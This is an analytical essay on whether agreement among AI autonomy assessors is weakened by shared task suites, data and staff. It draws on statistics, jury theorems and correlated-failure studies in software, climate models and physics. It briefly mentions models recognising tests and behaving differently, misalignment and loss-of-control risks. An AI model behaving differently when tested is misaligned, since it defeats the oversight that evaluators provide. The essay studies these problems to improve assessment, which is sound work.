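# Shared methods and staff as a source of correlated error in AI autonomy assessments

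## Autonomy assessments and who makes them

An autonomy assessment is a published judgement of how far an AI system can carry out long tasks without human help, and of the risk this creates. The tasks of most concern are those involved in AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish these assessments for their own models. Government institutes and independent bodies also test models. One independent body is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

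A full assessment contains an argument as well as test scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long example, with one part on automated research and another on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage in most of the remaining cases. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, may be more common than the company believes.

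### What the assessments are for

The first risk is that AI systems take over AI research. If a company uses its AI models to build better ones, each generation may speed up the next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which progress that would take many years at the current rate happens in months. People would then have months to update safeguards, laws and the assessments themselves for changes they had expected to take years.

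The second is loss of control. METR describes a future in which AI systems are broadly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human interests. It wants early warnings because decision-makers might miss the danger or fail to coordinate against it, and because events could move too fast for a response once the danger was obvious.

The two risks are connected, because a laboratory that hands its research to AI systems also sees less of what is going on. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude, its family of models, speeds up its work.

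### Developers, government bodies and independent evaluators

The main developers to publish autonomy assessments are Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini). They usually release a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, with each new model. Developers have the best access because they can examine unreleased models, training records and their own staff's working habits, but they are also judging their own products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that the public is right to be sceptical of firms "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

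Three government bodies matter most here. The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the British government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.

METR, an independent evaluator, has concentrated on what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous research. Donors fund it, and it takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, is based in London and is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them.

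The work of these bodies overlaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment evaluations by the UK institute and by Apollo Research. METR is a partner of the UK institute and gives the European AI Office technical help with assessing loss of control. Outsiders also depend on developers for access to anything confidential. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment.

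### Time horizons and capability thresholds

The term "time horizon" recurs in the verdicts. It means the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which an AI agent is estimated to succeed half the time. An eight-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, and the agent may finish in minutes.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Zinner describes two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model could meet it by substituting for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving at twice the earlier pace, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. For this second route, automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must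 plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more from AI than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes progress partly to bigger training runs and partly to better algorithms. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. The figure would be exactly 3 if the two had contributed equally before. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

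Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour, so doubling the rate with no extra computing power takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which leads Cotra to a very uncertain figure of about 10. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The match is suggestive, but Cotra's calculation relies on a simple model and the staff figure is based on impressions.

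### The verdicts of November 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and METR all published verdicts on AI autonomy in November 2026. Anthropic published one in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and another the next day in a securities filing; Zinner quotes both. OpenAI's verdict is in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the ratings.

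METR published three assessments. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) alongside that assessment. The third, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models.

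| Assessor | Date (2026) | What it judged | Verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 5 November | Pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because of AI | METR; Lorica |
| METR | 5 November | Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Catastrophic risk low; early-warning threshold plausibly crossed | METR |
| Anthropic | 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Has not met the automated-research threshold, with some uncertainty | Zinner |
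| Anthropic | 10 November | Its own rate of progress and future models | Threshold met, by expectation | Zinner |
| OpenAI | 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Astra rated High for AI self-improvement; Sol below High | EconoTimes |
| METR | 20 November | Public models | Research-relevant capabilities improving rapidly and getting harder to measure | Kinniment and colleagues |

The table covers only two developers and one evaluator, but they largely agree. Anthropic and METR both hold that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's High rating for Astra suggests a similar view. METR also accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. None of the three judges that a model can yet replace a laboratory's research staff, and according to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, that model does not seem close to doing so.

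The sharpest disagreement is about when Anthropic reached its threshold. In August the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had seen the private version of the report, calculated that the figures in it imply a factor of 1.97. It thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed by mid-July, but added that most of the relevant researchers, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. On 22 September, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it still saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI. In early November, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity, interpreted the public version of the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days after that post, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future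 models.

Anthropic and METR disagree less than it seems, because they had similar numbers and differed over which side of a threshold those numbers fell on. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in such measurements. METR's later estimate, for October, ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Lorica notes that it drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic's two verdicts, issued a day apart, are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. OpenAI's rating cannot settle the dispute, because it covers individual models and uses OpenAI's own scale.

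The gap between kinds of work is wider. Much of the evidence for a doubling comes from tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November added more open-ended tasks, and that the results on these were weaker. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Assessors who rely on automatically scored tasks could therefore all overstate how near AI is to doing research unaided.

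### Random error, correlated error and conflict of interest

Whether agreement among several assessors should reassure us depends on the kind of mistake they are likely to make.

Random errors go in different directions, since one assessor may happen to draw hard tasks while another gets a lucky run. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research, and four assessors estimate the speed-up at 1.7, 2.2, 1.9 and 2.2. Each estimate is wrong, but their average is exactly 2. Although real errors seldom cancel exactly, the average of many independent estimates tends to approach the true value.

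Correlated error is a mistake that several assessors tend to make in the same direction because they share a cause. Suppose the same four all use a task suite (a fixed collection of tasks, scored by set rules) that leaves out the work where AI helps most, and that this lowers every estimate by 0.5. They now report 1.2, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.7, for an average of 1.5. Adding a fifth assessor who uses the same suite would not help. A reader would not notice the error, because the four estimates are as close together as before. If all four instead used tasks that make AI look more capable than it is, their estimates would all be too high.

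A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias an assessor's judgement. A developer has a commercial interest in how its own model is assessed, and an evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it. These ties can cause correlated error when they bias several assessors in the same direction. Assessors with no such ties will also make correlated errors if they trust the same faulty test. METR has a policy of reducing its conflicts of interest and disclosing those that remain, which helps against bias from these ties but does not address errors from a shared test.

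Assessments from 2026 show why the distinction matters. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although it found the company's evidence inadequate and relied partly on its own evaluations. In September, Anthropic rated that risk low for Claude Mythos 5.1 and described the model's effect on its research as in line with current trends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. A reader that month could reasonably have concluded that two assessors agreed.

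Two months later, with far more access, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, remarks that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration; Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This does not prove a correlated error. One model can pose a low risk even when the company is progressing quickly, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its card for Opus 5.5. Still, METR changed its expectations when it saw new data, after several rounds of agreement had left them unchanged.

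Four of the six verdicts in the table concern one company, and METR reached two of those four using data that the company supplied and had the right to redact. If these assessors were wrong about how close AI is to automating AI research, would their errors be correlated?

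## Why shared errors weaken agreement

How much weight the assessors' agreement deserves depends on how closely their errors are related. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, written ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, knowing one assessor's error doesn't help predict another's. If ρ is 1, two equally accurate assessors always err by the same amount in the same direction.

### How many assessors a group is worth

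Suppose n assessors each estimate the same quantity, such as how many times faster a company's research now goes because of AI. Each estimate is the truth plus an error that averages zero over many such exercises. Every assessor's error has the same variance, σ² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two assessors have correlation ρ.

To find the variance of the group's average, start with the sum of the n errors. The assessors' own variances contribute nσ² to the variance of this sum. Each assessor can also be paired with n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair contributes ρσ². Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so:

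variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ does not change. We can split each error into a part that all the assessors share, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to each assessor, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cancels the assessor-specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

A group of k fully independent assessors would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for k gives the effective number of assessors, which is the number of independent ones whose average would be just as precise:

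effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Five assessors whose errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent assessors. Adding more assessors with the same correlation cannot raise this effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation of errors | 2 assessors | 5 assessors | 10 assessors | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | none |
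| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for decision-makers who consult several experts. They concentrated on errors that follow a joint normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several variables. A set of dependent sources is then equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and Clemen and Winkler found that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

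The spread among the estimates comes only from errors the assessors don't share, so a higher correlation makes the group look more precise. With five assessors and a correlation of 0.6, a reader who used the spread to estimate the variance of the average would expect 0.08σ². The true variance is 0.68σ², so the margin of error is nearly three times as wide as it seems.

The formula applies when every pair of assessors is equally correlated, but in real groups some pairs are more correlated than others. Two assessors whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are together worth 1.25 independent assessors. Adding a third who is equally accurate, but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs, raises the total to 2.25 with the best weighting. That is more than any number of assessors could reach if all were correlated at 0.6. A third assessor with larger errors would add less, so choosing assessors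 involves a trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

### When another agreeing report lowers confidence

Many autonomy verdicts are closer to a yes or no than to an estimate, because assessors are judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The useful measure for such reports is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false.

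In this example, which uses invented numbers, assessors judge whether a model is below a threshold. Each assessor reports "below" with probability 0.9 if the model is below the threshold and 0.3 if it is not, so one "below" report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent given the truth, the ratios multiply, giving 9 for two "below" reports and 27 for three. Someone who started with even odds would be about 96% confident after three such reports.

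Now suppose that all the assessors use one task suite, and that it has a 20% chance of a fault that makes everyone report "below" whether or not the claim is true. To keep the comparison fair, each assessor's overall probability of reporting "below" stays at 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.3 when it is false. A sound suite must then produce "below" with probability 0.875 when the claim is true, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.9, and with probability 0.125 when it is false, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

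The probability of two "below" reports is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875² = 0.8125 if the claim is true, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 3.8, compared with 9 for independent assessors. For three reports the probabilities are about 0.736 and 0.202, and the ratio drops to about 3.7.

| "Below" reports, all in agreement | Likelihood ratio, independent | Likelihood ratio, shared suite | Confidence in the claim, from even odds | Chance that the suite is faulty |
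|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 75.0% | 33% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.8 | 79.3% | 39% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 | 78.5% | 43% |
| 5 | 243 | 3.1 | 75.3% | 49% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2.1 | 67.2% | 66% |

(The last two columns are for the shared suite.)

Confidence falls because a longer run of unanimous results affects the two probabilities in the ratio differently. If the claim is false, three mistakes in a row by a sound suite are so rare that nearly all the probability of unanimity comes from the fault, and that probability cannot drop below 0.2. If the claim is true, a sound suite should still produce an occasional "above", so unanimity becomes less probable as the run grows, and the fault becomes a more likely explanation for it.

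One dissenting report would therefore strengthen the evidence for "below". In this example a faulty suite never produces "above", so two reports of "below" and one of "above" would prove that the suite is sound. The likelihood ratio for that split is 7, nearly twice the ratio for three reports of "below".

In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues worked out the general form of this effect and applied it to police line-ups. Earlier experiments suggested that a witness picks the real culprit 52% of the time and a given innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Gunn and colleagues assumed that 1 line-up in 100 is biased, for example because the suspect is conspicuous, and that witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, confidence in guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses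 and never reaches 95%. Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses in agreement are weaker evidence than three.

Similarly, under ancient Jewish law, a court of 23 judges acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all of them voted to convict. When Gunn and colleagues modelled such a court, they found that the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity. They warn that their exact curves are unlikely to be right, partly because judges talk to one another.

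Confidence falls with further agreement only if sound tests sometimes reject true claims; otherwise it levels off. Gunn and colleagues give the example of software that checks whether a large number is prime. A prime always passes, and each round passes a non-prime with a probability of at most one in four, so 64 rounds should cut the risk of accepting a non-prime to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number, and the chance of that happening over a month is more than 2⁸⁰ times larger than that risk. Running more rounds on the same computer cannot reduce the chance of such an error.

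If the faulty test remains slightly sensitive to the truth, confidence falls for a while and then rises again as reports accumulate. Gunn and colleagues add that when biases can take any strength, the result depends heavily on how common each strength is. At most a handful of bodies assess the same model's autonomy, so the drop from 3.8 to 3.7 hardly matters. The important loss is the drop from 27 to 3.7, which comes from a fault that is four times as likely to be absent as present.

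### Juries that share their evidence

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for trusting a majority. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors' votes are independent once the truth is fixed, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the jury grows. With 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right.

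Later theorists studied votes that are not independent. In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that shared information can make votes correlated even when no voter influences another. In the early models with dependent votes, majorities still became nearly infallible as long as the correlation was not too high, but they needed more voters.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, reached a more pessimistic result. They argue that jurors, and the members of many expert panels, respond to a shared body of evidence and have no separate contact with the facts. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, an ideal juror would vote to convict based on the evidence, and a larger jury would only make a conviction more likely. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence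 points to the correct verdict.

This limits what even a unanimous jury can establish. Suppose guilt and innocence start out equally likely, and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A unanimous "guilty" from a jury of any size then leaves at least a 10% chance that the defendant is innocent. A court that required 95% confidence could never convict, even with the ten million jurors in Dietrich and List's illustration.

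Adding evaluators helps with reading the evidence correctly. A second evaluator that goes through a developer's data can catch a mistake in the developer's analysis, but it cannot correct for something the data leave out. METR's change of view in November 2026 is consistent with this, since it followed access to new data.

Assessors can share more than evidence. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming and doesn't let them talk to each other. The economists may still make the same mistake because they read the same misleading bank accounts or rely on the same theory. Bad weather could have the same effect by giving them all headaches. Their votes become independent only if we hold all of these common causes fixed.

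Dietrich and Spiekermann use "problem" to mean the whole situation that the voters face, including the truth and every common cause. A problem is easy if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and hard otherwise. In one of their examples, half the problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are hard, with each voter right 49% of the time. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a very large group is right only half the time, because its majority is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

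They regard that example as unusual. Their own condition is that voters are at least as likely to face a problem they usually get right as one they get wrong equally often. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones, up to a ceiling set by the share of easy problems. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on easy problems and 30% on hard ones, and 80% of problems are easy. One voter is then right 62% of the time and a panel of three about 67%, but no panel of any size can do better than 80%.

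In autonomy assessments, a model might be an easy problem if its strengths and weaknesses show up on the usual tasks. It might be a hard one if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or if its main contribution to research is work that nobody has turned into a task. Assessors who all use the usual tasks would tend to be wrong together about a hard model. We cannot infer how many models are hard in this way from the theorem or from the assessors' agreement.

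### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

The obvious remedy is to gather different kinds of evidence. This follows what philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged the thesis in 2002 and 2003 with a model in which two reports from a single source can be better evidence than one report from each of two independent sources.

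*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) presents a simplified model. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a source has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report 20% of the time. One positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Two positive reports have a combined ratio of about 5.1 if they come from independent sources, but about 7.3 if they come from the same source.

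The repeated report does better because it tests the source. A source that gives random answers, with only one in five positive, would probably have returned a negative by now. A second positive report is therefore good evidence that the source is reliable, and a reliable source is always right. In this model, the repeated report has the advantage only if the source is more likely to be unreliable than reliable and its false positives are uncommon.

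Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science seldom give random answers, as a coin flip would. If a command calculates a misleading statistic from a set of data, running it again will produce the same misleading number. Claveau therefore models an unreliable source as having a fixed bias, so that it always gives the same answer. A second report from the same source then adds no evidence, and the likelihood ratio in the example stays at 2.25. Under this model, two fully independent sources always give stronger evidence than one source used twice.

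Sources are usually only partly independent. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Another group, ICARUS, could check the result with different detectors, but both groups used the same neutrino beam from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In Claveau's model, making such sources a little more independent can weaken the support for a hypothesis, but only when each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. When sources are that likely to be unreliable, a second positive report may be evidence that both are biased.

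Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that these exceptions come from an inconsistent way of measuring partial independence and disappear with a simpler measure. The thesis still does not hold in general, because exceptions remain in Bovens and Hartmann's original model and in one that Landes developed with Barbara Osimani, in which even reliable sources sometimes make mistakes.

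In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found a different kind of exception, in which reports on two different signs can support a hypothesis less than two reports on the same sign, even when the sources are probably reliable. Suppose that each of two signs has a 10% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A single source, which is 90% likely to be reliable, reports on both. If it is unreliable, it is equally likely to be biased towards positive and negative reports. By Claveau and Grenier's formulas, two positive reports on the same sign have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, while one positive report on each sign has a ratio of only about 1.1. Two rare signs are unlikely to appear together even if the hypothesis is true, so reports of both make it more likely that the source is biased. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is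 at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

The rule of thumb still seems sound for shared tests in autonomy assessments. A task suite that leaves out some kind of work will leave it out every time, so it resembles Claveau's biased source much more than a coin. Rerunning the suite will expose a lucky run or an unstable grading program but not the omission. The exceptions to the rule are more relevant to an assessor who collects many weak signs of research ability and reports them all through one channel of doubtful reliability.

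### Agreement because the answer is right

Assessors may also agree because they are right. Competent people who measure the same thing should get similar answers, so not every agreement is a sign of shared error.

Suppose the claim in the invented example is true half the time and the assessors share no fault. Each assessor then reports "below" in 60% of cases. If the reports were independent, two assessors would both say "below" in 36% of cases, but they do so in 45%. Their reports have a correlation of 0.375, even though their errors are unrelated, because both reports depend on whether the claim is true.

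The correlation that weakens agreement is the correlation between assessors' errors given the truth. Measuring it would require looking separately at cases where the claim was true and cases where it was false, and checking whether one assessor was more likely to be wrong when another was. Researchers in software engineering, climate science and physics have been able to measure shared errors because some of their questions have known answers.

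With the faulty suite, the correlation between two assessors' errors also depends on whether the model is above the threshold. It is about 0.58 for models above the threshold but only about 0.03 for models below it, because both assessors would usually report "below" for those anyway. A long record of agreement on models that later proved to be weak would therefore be almost no help in detecting this kind of fault. The fault might not become clear until every assessor had passed a dangerous model.

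### Comparing models on a shared instrument

Shared methods also make comparisons more precise. Suppose someone measures two AI models on the same task suite, and the errors in the two scores each have variance σ² and have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the difference between the scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ), because the error they share cancels when we subtract one from the other. With a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.8σ², compared with 2σ² for two unrelated suites. If every assessor invented its own tasks, it would be much harder to tell whether this year's models were better than last year's.

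The same holds for ratios. If a suite inflates every time horizon by 50%, models with true horizons of 4 and 8 hours will seem to have horizons of 6 and 12 hours. Both figures are wrong, but the conclusion that the horizon has doubled is correct.

How much a shared error matters depends on the question. When Anthropic asks whether its pace of progress has doubled, it is comparing the present with an earlier period, so a constant measurement error would largely cancel. Whether a model could replace the company's research staff is an absolute judgement, so the full error would remain.

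Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels a shared error only if the error affects both models equally, and METR's weaker results on open-ended tasks give some reason to doubt this. If recent models have improved mainly at work that is easy to score, a suite of such work overstates the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. Part of the error would then remain after subtraction, and every assessor who used the suite would overestimate the rate of progress.

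## Measured dependence in software, climate science and physics

Researchers in software engineering, climate science and physics checked results from groups that had worked separately against known answers, and found that the groups made some of the same mistakes.

### Programs that failed together

N-version programming guards against programming mistakes. Several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input.

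Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs used radar data to determine whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests to enter the experiment, because a common set might have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

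Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Contact between classmates cannot explain these shared failures, because they also occurred between universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is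 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes.

Majority voting would still have helped. According to the published counts, a program chosen at random fails on about 700 inputs in a million. A system of three randomly chosen programs that fails whenever at least two of them do would fail on about 37 in a million, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs failed independently, the system would fail on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

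The average pair of programs in these data failed together about 36 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though the correlation between two programs' failures averages only about 0.02. By the effective-number formula, 27 programs with that correlation are worth about 18 independent ones, but the formula describes the precision of an average and is a poor guide to rare failures. A low correlation between AI assessors would likewise give little assurance that they won't all miss the same dangerous model.

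Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never meet can fail together. Take everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose programs fail on input x. If we pick two of these people at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

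If the programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so otherwise the programs fail together more often than that. For example, suppose each of the hardest 2% of inputs causes half of all programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two independent programs would fail together on 1 input in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 200.

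Keeping AI assessors apart would not make their errors independent either, if some models are harder to judge than others. The students in the experiment also had fewer sources of shared error than AI assessors have, because they worked alone from a specification that earlier researchers had already tested and corrected. Assessors read one another's methods, sometimes change employers within the field, and work to thresholds whose wording is open to dispute.

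Nobody could repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment on autonomy assessors, because it relied on a trusted program and a million inputs. Assessors issue only a handful of verdicts a year, and there are no trusted answers to check them against. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even in software, experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the system must almost never fail.

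### Climate models with a common ancestry

Climate scientists often average the projections of many models in the hope that the errors will cancel. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a set of 24 was equivalent to. They compared each model's simulation of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind, and mapped each model's errors for each quantity. If two models' maps are highly correlated, the models go wrong in the same places.

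The maps had a lot in common. Depending on the quantity, the average correlation between two models was roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Pennell and Reichler then averaged all the models' maps to find their common error. With this common error removed, the 24 models were worth about 9 independent ones by one method and 7.5 by another. With the common error left in, the second method gave only three or four. (The first method largely ignores the common error, so it could not show the difference.)

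These figures differ by a factor of two or more because they use different definitions of independence. Annan and Hargreaves (2017) complain that climate scientists often mention independence but rarely define it. The lower figure is the appropriate one for estimating how far the 24-model average might be from the truth, because the average still contains the error the models share.

Even the lower figure overstates the effective number of independent models. For n models whose errors all have correlation ρ, the second method gives n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ²]. The formula for the precision of an average uses ρ instead of ρ², which gives a smaller number when the correlation is moderate. A result of three or four would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5, at which the average of 24 models is only about as precise as the average of two independent ones.

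Shared ancestry is one cause of correlated error among climate models. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. They found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in a sequel also called *Climate model genealogy*, found that most models in the next generation were closely tied to their predecessors and that some exchanged ideas and code with other models. The new models also matched observations better than the old ones, so a field's models can become more accurate without becoming more diverse.

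However, closely related models explain little of the lost diversity. When Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that had a near relative in the set, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. Most of the similarity was shared across the whole set. They suggest that modellers everywhere use similar resolutions, numerical techniques and approximations for processes too small to simulate directly.

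This result is a reason not to judge independence by counting organisations. Two evaluators with no staff in common could still share most of their errors if both score agents on short, well-defined computer tasks. But the result doesn't show that shared staff are unimportant in AI, where people who design a method may take it with them to their next employer.

This measurement would be much harder to make for autonomy assessments. Pennell and Reichler could compare climate models' errors across whole regions of the globe for 35 quantities because they had observations to subtract from the models' output. An autonomy assessor may produce one verdict and a few scores for each AI model, and has no comparable observations to check them against. Pennell and Reichler also acknowledge that skill at simulating today's climate may have little to do with skill at simulating trends. Assessors who forecast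 how quickly AI will accelerate research have the same difficulty, since good measurements of current AI models would not prove the forecast right.

### Physical constants and the accepted value

Physicists attach a margin of error to each measurement, and better measurements later show whether the margin was wide enough. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) used such comparisons to test how well physicists judge their own uncertainty. A 98% interval should miss the true value 2% of the time. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, the intervals missed for 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the miss rate ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

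Overconfidence of this kind can occur without correlated error, because each physicist could underestimate a different problem. But sometimes others could easily share the same problem. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air, and anyone else who used that value would have made the same mistake. Henrion and Fischhoff also describe six measurements of a quantity in particle physics, all made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate results differ from their average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explains the gap.

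The speed of light is a better-documented case. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes measurements from 1935 to 1941 that settled on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low. In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 km/s, plus or minus 4. The modern value is about 299,792.5 km/s. Birge later counted eight results, from six investigators using four different methods, that agreed twice as closely as their margins of error implied.

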